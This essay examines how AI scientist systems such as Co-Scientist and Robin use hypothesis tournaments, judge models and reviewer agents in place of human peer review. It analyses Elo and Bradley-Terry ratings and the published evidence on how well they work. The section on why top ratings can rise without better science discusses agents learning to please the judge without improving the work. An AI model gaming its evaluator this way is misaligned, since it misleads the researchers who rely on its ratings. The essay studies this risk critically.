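# Tournaments, debates and reviewer agents in AI scientist systems, and how well they replace human peer review

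## What criticism, replication and credit do in human science

An AI scientist system is software in which one or more agents carry out stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, writing papers and reviewing them. An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and tools that takes several steps towards a goal. The category is not sharply defined. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as autonomous if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step.

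Google's Co-Scientist covers the early part of research. A scientist sets a research goal, and agents that run on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, debate them and refine the best into a research proposal for people to test. Google announced it in February 2025 as "AI co-scientist" and published it in *Nature* in May 2026. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, goes from idea to finished paper, but only within machine learning, where the experiments run on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. The system first collects ideas and drops those too close to the existing literature, then writes and runs the code, writes the paper, and reviews it.

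Co-Scientist and the AI Scientist each include a version of peer review. In *Co-Scientist*, Google DeepMind (2026) calls one of the system's agents a "virtual peer reviewer". The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer scores each paper using the reviewing guidelines of a leading machine-learning conference and votes to accept or reject it.

AI scientist systems include automated reviewers mainly because of the volume of work to be judged. Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions, and most of its computation goes into checking hypotheses. Yamada's team needed to compare many versions of their system, each producing papers, and name judging output at scale as a central challenge. The volume grows further when agents work in populations. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a running society of some ten thousand research agents that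 compete for computing time. One small call for proposals there drew nearly a hundred. The labour of writing a proposal limits how many human scientists submit, but it doesn't limit agents. Much of what agents submit is also repetitive and has to be discarded. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 model-generated research ideas were not duplicates.

Yamada's team warn that automatic paper-writing could overwhelm human peer review. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that every manuscript creates demand for evaluation, while agents can produce claims without any matching growth in reliable scrutiny. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the creators of The AI Scientist, envisions "entire scientific communities of AI agents"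 whose discoveries build on one another. Such a community would need some counterpart to the ways human scientists decide which of their colleagues' claims to build on.

### Finding errors, testing results, rewarding work

Those arrangements do at least three separable jobs. Criticism finds errors, replication tests whether findings hold, and credit rewards people for publishing, criticizing and replicating work.

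Criticism works by reading and arguing. Its most formal version is refereeing, or peer review, in which a journal or conference asks experts to judge a manuscript before it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) describes peer review as a screen for sound method, originality and significance. Referees screen imperfectly, and two of them often disagree about the same paper. John Stuart Mill thought that criticism improves beliefs as well as correcting them, while Karl Popper thought that its purpose is to eliminate false theories. Co-Scientist does a bit of both, since its tournament moves weak hypotheses down a ranking and another agent reworks the ones at the top.

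Referees mostly do not repeat the experiments they review, so checking that a result is real is left to replication. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each use their own data. For example, if a team reports that a new training trick makes an image classifier two points more accurate, a colleague who gets the same gain by running the team's code on the team's images has reproduced the result. To replicate it, the colleague would have to find the gain again with fresh code and new images. If a bug in the original code let test images into the training set, rerunning that code on the same data would reproduce the false gain every time.

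Reproduction is the less demanding test and should suit software that can run code continuously, though it requires records. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. In 151 cases, or 55.1%, the replication found a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The replications were large enough that they would rarely have missed an effect of the original size, but they might have missed a smaller one, so a failed replication does not prove the original claim false. Still, journals had published all of these claims, including those that failed to replicate,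 so criticism before publication is evidently no substitute for replication.

Researchers need a reason to criticise and replicate each other's work, and credit is supposed to provide it. Credit is the recognition, and the resources that follow it, that researchers gain when others accept their discoveries. The philosopher David Hull argued that this is enough to keep science honest, because scientists need their reputation to get grants, collaborators and prizes, and they risk losing it if they cheat. But if they are unlikely to be caught, the desire for credit becomes a reason to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before it was debunked. The entry also cites work by John Ioannidis and others on how rarely researchers attempt replications and how contradicted results persist in the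 literature. Credit goes mostly to new findings. As Törnberg notes, academic rewards favour producing research over reviewing it, so checking has long depended on professional habit and goodwill.

### Merton's norms

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of that habit in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He wrote it when totalitarian states were attacking the autonomy of science, to explain what scientists were defending. He described four norms, which scientists learn through instruction and example and which their colleagues enforce with sanctions. The norms help science work, but Merton insisted that scientists also believe they are right.

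- Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. The Haber process for making ammonia goes on working whatever a Nuremberg decree may say about the race of its inventor.
- "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries uncommunicated, earned admiration for his talent and disapproval for his silence.
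- Disinterestedness means that the institution holds private motives in check. A researcher tempted to beat a rival with an invented result has to reckon with expert colleagues who can test it.
- Organized skepticism means suspending judgement until evidence and logic have had their say, even about matters that others hold sacred. A scientist who examines a government's doctrine of race as coolly as a claim about gas pressure is following this norm, and may pay for it.

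Recognition is thus the only property a scientist has in a discovery, which in Merton's view explains why scientists fight so bitterly over who came first. The second norm also has a practical side that matters for machines. The framework in Longino

*Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), a philosopher's account of what makes criticism effective, begins with public forums, and critics can only assess what they can see. *Symposium* (2026), which proposes a system of shared records for communities of research agents, starts from the same observation that review, citation and replication all require the community to see how someone arrived at a claim and what supports it.

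Merton, writing about disinterestedness, saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and attributed the rarity of fraud in science to close policing by fellow experts. Fraud has looked less rare since the Wakefield case. If honesty comes from the institution, designers of agent societies could perhaps build the institution and put agents in it. But the policing requires results that others can test, and researchers who answer to their peers and have something to lose. Agents can produce testable results, but making them answerable is harder because an operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest with identifiable people or organisations behind the agents.

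### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

Merton's norms describe how scientists ought to behave, while Helen Longino asks what a community must be like for its criticism to be useful. Her starting point is that data alone never settle which theory is right. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones drive such behaviour and are not a by-product of it. Researchers seldom state such assumptions and often do not notice them, but criticism from people with other points of view brings them into the open.

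Longino gives four conditions under which it can do so:

1. There are publicly recognised venues for criticism of evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. There is uptake. Tolerating dissent is not enough, and the community's beliefs have to change over time in response to it. A field that prints objections to a famous result and goes on citing the result as before fails here.
3. There are public standards to which critics can appeal. The standards oblige members to answer relevant criticism, spare them from having to answer every other kind, and are themselves open to challenge.
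4. There is equality of intellectual authority. Agreement must not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenters. A beginner need not count for as much as an expert on every question, and in a later essay, *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino calls the condition "tempered equality".

These four criteria are a better standard for judging machine reviewing than a count of errors caught, because they also cover what happens after a critic has spoken. But Longino points out in the later essay that a community may meet all four and still be wrong about something every member takes for granted. Nobody inside the community will question the assumption, and it may even look stronger for having survived so much honest criticism. The remedy is criticism from other communities, if any are available.

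### The machine counterparts

AI scientist systems contain engineered versions of all these activities, though few systems contain every one.

| Mechanism | What happens | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament and debate | Hypotheses meet in pairs, or agents argue for rival answers, before a judgement on which is better | Criticism |
| Reviewer agent | An agent reads a hypothesis or paper and returns objections, scores or a verdict | Refereeing |
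| Re-running agent | An agent runs the code again or repeats the study | Replication (reproduction, if code and data are the same) |
| Rating and compute allocation | Highly rated hypotheses or proposals get further work or more computing time | Credit |

Research City comes close to combining criticism, replication and credit. Panels of judge agents score proposals before any money is awarded, and "skeptic" agents compete for funds to replicate or refute other agents' results, without exchanging messages with the agents whose work they check. Its currency, called credit, consists of dollars of compute. This is narrower than Merton's recognition, which steers resources but also motivates people to work and to look for mistakes.

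Human reviewers are separate people with their own training and stakes. A referee may have a career to protect or a rival theory to defend, which is a motive to find fault and sometimes to be unfair. Agents have the advantage of having no such rivalries, but those in one system often share a model. Co-Scientist's proposing, reviewing and ranking agents all run on Gemini, so they may share errors that none of them can notice. This is an extreme form of Longino's community of the like-minded. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, warn of false consensus among agents for this reason. Robin, a drug-discovery system from the research organisation FutureHouse, instead uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nature Asia (2026). Mixing suppliers probably helps, although Asaria and colleagues cite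 evidence that agents start out much alike even across model families.

The agents in a system usually share an owner as well. Yamada's team built both the agent that writes papers and the agent that reviews them, then used the reviewer's scores as evidence that the papers get better with newer models. The team had first tested the reviewer against conference decisions on human papers. They also sent three of the system's papers to human reviewers at a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

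## How a hypothesis tournament works

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. A judge model, a language model that decides which of two outputs is better, compares two hypotheses at a time, and each result raises or lowers their ratings. The ratings determine which hypotheses the system develops further and which it shows to the scientist. Google DeepMind traces the approach to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II, which improved largely by playing against versions of themselves. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but Co-Scientist relies on a Gemini model to pick the better hypothesis, and that model can be wrong.

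### From a research goal to a reviewed hypothesis

Google's team asked its AI co-scientist for existing drugs that could work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, report that some of the drugs it suggested suppressed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Suppose one candidate blocks the way cells deal with misfolded proteins. The idea is that leukaemia cells depend on this process more than healthy cells do.

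Co-Scientist first turns the scientist's request into a research plan that records their goal, preferences and constraints. The Supervisor agent uses this plan to create a queue of tasks for the other agents. It also divides computing time among them and adjusts the division during the run, for example if reworked hypotheses are doing better in the tournament than new ones.

The Generation agent receives the goal and the plan, and returns hypotheses with proposals for testing them. It searches the web and reads papers, or it simulates a debate among experts and draws hypotheses from it. It can also reason through chains of assumptions. For example, if leukaemia cells make unusually large amounts of protein, they probably have more misfolded protein to clear, so a drug that stops them clearing it might kill them. Later in a run, the agent looks for areas that the existing hypotheses don't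 cover. The scientist can contribute ideas too.

The Reflection agent, the "virtual peer reviewer", receives the misfolding hypothesis and returns a review. It has several kinds of review at its disposal:

- The initial review uses no search tools. It quickly throws out ideas that are plainly wrong, already known or unsafe.
- The full review searches the literature, and checks the reasoning and the novelty of the hypothesis against what it finds.
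- Deep verification splits the hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, and checks each one out of context. One assumption here is that the compound kills leukaemia cells at a dose that patients could tolerate. If that is false the idea is dead, whereas a mistake about a side detail may be easy to repair.
- The observation review looks for puzzling results in earlier experiments that the hypothesis would explain.
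- The simulation review goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for the point where it would fail.
- The tournament review uses the results so far, and the faults that keep recurring, to improve the agent's full reviews.

The Reflection agent makes more separate passes over one idea than most human referees do, but every pass depends on text and databases. If the literature is wrong about how leukaemia cells handle misfolded proteins, Reflection cannot run an experiment to find out.

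### A match between two hypotheses

A hypothesis that survives review enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses, using their reviews, and picks a winner. If both rank near the top, it first simulates a scientific debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison instead. Debates take more computation, so it makes sense to use them where the order matters most, provided that they improve the verdict, which has to be tested separately.

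The debates are also meant to reduce the influence of the order in which the judge reads the two entries. *BioDisco* (2025), which presents another multi-agent hypothesis generator, reports that the item read first had a statistically significant advantage in comparisons of novelty and verifiability, but found not enough evidence of such an effect for relevance and significance.

A pool of 1,000 hypotheses contains 499,500 pairs. Comparing them all would take too much computation, so the system has to choose which pairs to compare. The Proximity agent receives the hypotheses and the research goal, and returns a graph of how similar the hypotheses are. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, this agent organises the matches and removes duplicates. Similar hypotheses are more likely to be matched, so the misfolding compound will often be compared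 with other drugs that act on the same process. New and top-ranked hypotheses get their matches first, because a new hypothesis's starting rating of 1200 doesn't yet reflect its quality, and ranking mistakes matter more near the top than near the bottom.

The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, which is the probability of winning if there are no draws. For hypothesis A, with rating $R_A$, against hypothesis B, with rating $R_B$, the expected score is

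$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If the misfolding hypothesis, still at 1200, meets a rival at 1400, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5. Since 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, the misfolding hypothesis has an expected score of 1/4.16, or 0.24. With K set to 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise its rating by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224 and lower the rival's to 1376. A loss would lower its rating by only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

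Repeated matches push the rating gap towards the right size. If these two hypotheses are in fact equally likely to win, the newcomer at first gains 24 points half the time and loses 8 half the time, so the gap tends to close. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) shows that for two players, the expected change is zero at exactly one gap, where the formula's prediction matches how often each player wins. In a hypothesis tournament the judge model decides who wins, so that gap depends on how often it picks each hypothesis.

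### Reworked versions and feedback

If the misfolding hypothesis climbs the rankings, it goes to the Evolution agent, which generates new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones. The agent may search the literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, simplify a proposal or merge two good ones. Sometimes it generates a deliberately different hypothesis. For the misfolding hypothesis, it might suggest giving the compound together with an existing chemotherapy drug.

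In Co-Scientist, the new version enters the tournament with a rating of 1200 and competes with its parent instead of replacing it. Keeping the parent is sensible because language models sometimes make a text worse when asked to improve it, and a system that overwrote its best hypothesis with each revision could lose a good idea. A bad revision should lose its matches, and even a good one has to earn its rating by winning, since it inherits no points.

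The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates from the whole tournament, summarizes the patterns in them, and writes the scientist an overview of the best hypotheses. The system appends the summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. For example, if reviewers keep objecting that drug proposals ignore toxicity, that complaint will be in the agents' prompts when they write the next batch. The Generation agent uses this feedback selectively, so that it doesn't fit every new idea to the reviewers' usual objections.

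The Gemini model's weights don't change during a run, so any improvement comes from the text in its prompts and from the choice of hypotheses to develop. In Longino's terms this is a kind of uptake, because criticism of one hypothesis changes how agents write later ones. It's also a closed loop, because the system uses its own verdicts to decide what to keep, revise or learn from. Gottweis and Natarajan write that the system's self-improvement relies on the Elo ratings from its tournaments, and note that these ratings are "not based on an independent ground truth".

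### Other ways to rank by comparison

Elo ratings are a running estimate of a simpler statistical model. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each entry a positive strength $s$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Setting each entry's strength to 10^(rating/400) gives the Elo formula. The hypothesis rated 1400 is then 3.16 times as strong as the one rated 1200.

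A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results together to find the strengths that make them most probable. Elo updates the strengths one match at a time, so the order of the matches matters. Suppose two hypotheses both start at 1200 and win one match each against the other. With K at 32, the winner of the first match rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. The loser then wins the second match and gains 17.5 points, more than the 16 at stake in the first, because it was rated lower. The hypothesis that won first ends up slightly behind, at 1198.5 against 1201.5, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit would rate them equally. Bradley-Terry is probably the better choice for a fixed pool, while Elo is convenient when new hypotheses keep arriving, as they do in Co-Scientist.

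Swiss-system pairing, also used in chess, is a rule for choosing matches, and it works with either way of estimating strength. In each round, entries with similar scores so far play each other, without rematches, and none are eliminated. Thirty entries would need 435 matches for each to play every other, but five Swiss rounds take 75. Every entry also plays the same number of matches, which Co-Scientist can't guarantee because its hypotheses arrive at different times and the top-ranked ones get priority.

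Robin, FutureHouse's drug-discovery system, uses the Bradley-Terry approach. Given the name of a disease, Robin proposes ten mechanisms that might cause it, each paired with a laboratory test for drugs that act on that mechanism. It ranks these pairs, then proposes and ranks 30 drugs to try in the top pair's test. People run the experiments, and Robin analyses the results and proposes more drugs.

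*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks entries by having a judge model compare them in pairs. With 25 entries or fewer, the judge compares every pair, which takes at most 300 comparisons. With more than 25, it compares 300 pairs chosen at random. The ten mechanisms need only 45 comparisons, while the 30 drugs need the full 300, and each drug appears in 20 on average. Robin then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results.

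OpenAI's o4-mini writes Robin's hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them. To bring the judge closer to human preferences, the team asked experts to compare pairs of drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the results to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what random selection would give. Some agreement was likely because the instructions were based on experts' choices, but this is still a fair result for a ranking that only has to produce a shortlist.

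The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This doesn't show that the judge was more accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer proposal would be 100% consistent. The experts' 61% is not far above the 50% expected from random choice, so many of these pairs must have been close to a toss-up even for people who know the field, and it's unclear how well any judge could do by imitating them.

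Ghareeb's team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and tested the five drugs it ranked highest on retinal cells. They gave the data back to Robin, and in a later round it proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which worked better in the cells than the best of the first five. Robin's ranking therefore gets new laboratory evidence between rounds, while Co-Scientist can run many rounds of its tournament without any.

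### Where the arithmetic breaks

Both Elo and Bradley-Terry give each entry a single strength. This implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A judge that weighs several qualities may not behave like that. Take three hypotheses whose order differs from one criterion to the next:

| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
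| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose the judge compares hypotheses on novelty, plausibility and testability, and prefers whichever is ahead on two of the three. A beats B on novelty and plausibility, B beats C on novelty and testability, and C beats A on plausibility and testability. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a circle, and no set of ratings can reproduce all three.

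Elo still produces ratings when preferences are circular, but Hamilton and colleagues prove that the ratings it settles around then depend on who plays whom. Their proof compares different chains of matches, which the three hypotheses above can illustrate. Suppose the judge's preferences stay the same throughout and each favourite wins 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. If A and C never meet, the ratings settle around 1300 for A, 1200 for B and 1100 for C, so A leads C by 200 points even though C would usually beat it. If A and B never meet, B comes top with 1300, C has 1200 and A is last with 1100. If all three pairs meet equally often, all three hypotheses settle around 1200.

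This can't be detected from the ratings alone. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed pattern of matches connecting all the players yields exactly one set of final ratings, so a tournament full of circles can look settled. Co-Scientist's pattern isn't fixed, because higher-rated hypotheses play more matches. Hamilton and colleagues cite work showing that ratings may fail to converge when the choice of opponents depends on current ratings, and they link this to the same dependence on who plays whom.

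How serious this is for research hypotheses depends on how often judge models make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Hamilton and colleagues propose a statistic for measuring how circular a whole set of comparisons is. *CurmElo*, a method for ranking preferences from forced choices, scores each item by the number of cycles it appears in. It also detects "polarizing" items, which some people strongly like and others strongly dislike. An Elo rating hides such disagreement, which could matter in science because a bold hypothesis that divides the experts may deserve an experiment more than one that everybody finds quite good.

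Ratings based on a few matches are noisy. If a hypothesis plays 20 matches against opponents of its own strength, the standard error of its estimated rating, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is nearly 80 points. Each of Robin's drugs received about that many comparisons, so the ranking should be better at separating strong candidates from weak ones than at ordering candidates close in rank. With five matches, the error is around 155 points. A Bradley-Terry fit also can't give a finite strength to a hypothesis that has won every match, unless the designer adds an assumption that keeps the estimate finite.

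Elo ratings keep some noise however many matches are played. With K at 32, even a late match between equals moves each rating by 16 points. A hypothesis that always faced equals would typically be about 50 points off its proper rating. A smaller K would reduce this error, but good new hypotheses would take longer to rise.

Finally, a rating only has meaning within its pool. The formulas use differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would change no prediction. A rating of 1400 in a pool of poor leukaemia hypotheses may represent a worse idea than 1200 in a pool of good ones. Even within a single run, ratings would not be comparable between two groups of hypotheses that were never matched against each other, as Hamilton and colleagues point out. Co-Scientist makes matches between similar hypotheses more likely but still allows others, so its groups should stay connected,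 though perhaps by only a few matches. The best hypothesis from a weak family of drugs could then keep a high rating for quite a while by beating others from that family.

### Why top ratings can rise without better science

Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, and each match only moves points from one hypothesis to another. As long as no hypothesis leaves the tournament, the average rating therefore stays at exactly 1200, even if the hypotheses improve. Progress can only show up elsewhere in the ratings, usually at the top. Gottweis and Natarajan report that the rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the ten best rise as Co-Scientist spends more time computing.

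A small part of any rise in the top ratings comes from ratings spreading out from their common starting point. Even an excellent new hypothesis takes time to climb. If it starts at 1200 and K is 32, five straight wins against opponents rated 1200 would raise it only to about 1273. But top ratings can keep rising after that, for two reasons unrelated to better science.

The highest rating can rise simply because the pool grows. Suppose all the hypotheses are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, with the scatter of 50 points described above. The highest rating would then average about 1277 in a pool of 10, 1325 in a pool of 100 and 1362 in a pool of 1,000, even though the leader is no better than the hypothesis in last place. If the hypotheses do differ in quality and the judge can tell, the best of 1,000 probably is better than the best of 10. But that gain comes from taking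 more samples, and it would appear even if the agents learned nothing during the run. Comparing equally large batches of early and late hypotheses would remove this effect.

Feedback can raise the ratings of later hypotheses without making them better. Agents write these hypotheses after reading a summary of what reviewers and judges objected to in earlier ones. If the judge favors long descriptions of molecular mechanisms, the summary may well recommend more detail about mechanisms, and later drug proposals will then beat earlier ones whether or not the drugs are more likely to work. The feedback may also be right. Proposals that deal with toxicity because reviewers kept complaining about it are better proposals. Ratings would rise in both cases, and telling them apart requires an outside expert whose preferences did not shape the hypotheses or, better, an experiment.

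## Whether a higher rating means a better hypothesis

Google's team has tested Co-Scientist's output through outside expert review, laboratory experiments and some simpler checks. Most of these tests assess whether the system's best hypotheses are any good. Few test whether a hypothesis rated 1500 is more likely to be right than one rated 1300, although this has to be true for ratings to be a good guide to which hypotheses deserve more work.

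### Ratings that the system awards itself

The tournament provides the weakest evidence, because the system's own judge awarded the ratings, and they can rise without any improvement in the science. Top ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals, so the choice of topics is very unlikely to explain the rise. Testing 200 more goals wouldn't solve the problem, because the same judge would score them.

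Gottweis and Natarajan also describe a comparison between systems on 15 open research goals, which seven experts supplied along with their own best guesses at a solution. Co-Scientist earned a higher Elo rating than several other models. The comparison somewhat favored it, though, because its hypotheses had already been revised in rounds in response to the same kind of judgment that determined the ratings.

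### Questions with known answers

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. Google's team gave Co-Scientist the questions as research goals and compared the tournament ratings of its answers with the answer key. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This is better evidence than the results from the 203 goals, because the judge had no influence on the answer key.

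How much the ranking contributed depends on how good the answers were to begin with. Picking an answer at random would do almost as well as picking the top-rated one if 75% of the answers in the pool were correct, but much worse if only 50% were. Newer models get most GPQA questions right at the first attempt, so ranking their answers can add little.

GPQA is also a limited stand-in for open research. Its questions have known answers, and the facts behind them are mostly in the literature the judge model was trained on, so the judge can recognise a correct answer. Nobody knows whether an untested drug will kill leukaemia cells, so the judge has to rate such a proposal by how plausible it looks.

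The multiple-choice format also helps. Each question has one correct option out of four, so several attempts will often agree, and a majority vote might do as well as a tournament. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AInstein*, a study of how well language models solve research problems from memory, that a "majority answer" isn't well defined for free-form research proposals. For example, ten proposals for treating leukaemia may each name a different drug.

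A more serious difference is that GPQA tests only whether a judge picks the answer that experts already accept. A judge that always sided with the textbook would do very well, but it would also reject any true hypothesis that contradicted the textbook. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes this tension in the agents themselves, where those tuned for caution drift towards what is already known and those tuned for originality make more mistakes.

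Even on GPQA, a rating isn't a probability of being correct. One could find the share of answers rated above 1400 that were right, but that share would not apply to a pool of leukaemia drug proposals, most of which may be wrong. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, would like agents to recognise when they don't know something. He points to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. According to Google DeepMind, nobody has yet managed this for open-ended scientific reasoning.

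### Tests of single components

Google's team also tested parts of the system separately. In one test, the reviewer rated the novelty of ideas that had already been published, which should score low. Their average score was 6.14 without search and 2.38 with it. So the model's memory is a poor guide to what others have published, and search helps a great deal. But a reviewer that marks every idea down when given search results could produce the same drop, so the scores of new ideas matter too.

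Another test concerned the Meta-review agent's feedback to the other agents. The team measured how well the system predicted which answers were correct, with and without this feedback, using a statistic called AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC has a simple meaning. Take one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and ask how often the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

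$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

A coin toss gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. On one set of questions, the feedback raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. Out of 100 pairs, the system would order about 52 correctly without the feedback and about 60 with it. This is a useful gain, but it leaves about 40 pairs in the wrong order. On another set, the AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.634, or about one more correctly ordered pair in 200.

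The second gain is probably too small to matter even if it is real. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUC near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.04, eight times the size of the gain. Comparing two versions of a system on the same answers cancels some of this noise, but hardly enough to make a gain of half a percentage point meaningful.

These numbers count against the worry that feedback only teaches agents to please the judge, because they measure correctness. The effect also seems to vary a lot between kinds of question, and nobody knows which kind leukaemia research resembles.

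### Ratings by human experts

Human experts judged Co-Scientist's output on 11 of the 15 research goals. They ranked it against the output of three other models without knowing which system had produced what. Co-Scientist's mean rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. On scales from 1 to 5, its output averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

The experts preferred Co-Scientist, as Gottweis and Natarajan say, but only slightly. Its mean rank was 2.36, and the other three models must have averaged about 2.55 between them. Random ranking would give a mean of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 for only 11 goals, so 2.36 is well within what chance would produce.

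The experts who evaluated Co-Scientist had set the goals themselves. This helps because they knew the problems well and wanted them solved, but they also already had views about what a good answer looks like. An expert who has worked on a problem for years may favour a proposal close to their own best guess. And if only one expert evaluated the proposals for each goal, we can't tell how far a second would have agreed.

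This study compared Co-Scientist with other models. Its result would have been the same even if the tournament had ranked Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the wrong order, as long as the few that reached the experts were decent. To test the ratings, the experts would have had to compare high-rated with low-rated hypotheses from the same run, without seeing the ratings.

### Laboratory tests

Though small, the laboratory tests are the strongest evidence that Co-Scientist can be useful, because their results don't depend on anyone's taste in hypotheses.

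| Test | Worked | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| "Novel" drug candidates for the same disease | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

The intervals are wide, so such counts support only rough estimates. They are calculated as if the tested hypotheses were a random sample of similar ones, which is a generous assumption because experts chose them from the top of Co-Scientist's lists.

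In the leukaemia experiment, a drug succeeded if it suppressed cancer cells in a dish. Many drugs do that at some dose, particularly if they already treat other cancers, and most of them never help a patient. Three successes out of five would be impressive if one in twenty randomly chosen drugs passed the same test, but unremarkable if half did. Including a handful of randomly chosen drugs in the experiment would have helped to estimate that rate.

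The "novel" candidates were drugs with no earlier published evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. The one that worked, KIRA6, blocks an enzyme that cells use to respond to misfolded proteins. Its success is stronger evidence for the system than a success among the first five, because the system could not simply have found the answer in the literature.

The one case with a human competitor is a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs from his own reading of the literature, and Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration.

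The result is encouraging, and the comparison was fair in that all five drugs faced the same kind of test. But if two of the five were going to work no matter who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. One expert's two choices are also weak evidence about experts in general.

None of these tests shows that a high rank predicts success, because nobody tested low-ranked hypotheses. Suppose Co-Scientist ranks 100 leukaemia drugs and three of the five tested from the top work. The published results don't show how many of the drugs at the bottom would also work. The tournament would be extremely valuable if only 5% of them did, but if 60% did, it would have achieved nothing, and the successes would be due to the Generation agent or to the experts who drew up the shortlist.

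The experts picked the drugs they found most promising from an already promising list, so a success reflects both the ranking and their judgement. This is a sensible way to find a drug, but it makes the ranking's contribution hard to measure. Robin's developers also left the lower ranks untested.

The published cases are a selection. According to Google DeepMind, researchers from more than 100 institutions took part in developing and testing Co-Scientist. Some of them presumably got hypotheses that failed or that they never tested. Without a count of those hypotheses, the success rate across all users is unknown, and it is probably lower than in the cases Google describes. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientist systems, but calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised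 hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

### The bacterial gene-transfer case

The best-known result involves an experiment that had already been done. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread resistance to antibiotics. One family of them is found in many species, and Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working out how it spreads so widely. These elements build their own protein shells but take their tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which kind of cell an element can enter, so an element that can use tails from different viruses can enter different species.

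In 2024, before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own first. Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, so he wrote to Google to ask. Google confirmed that its system had not had access to the unpublished work.

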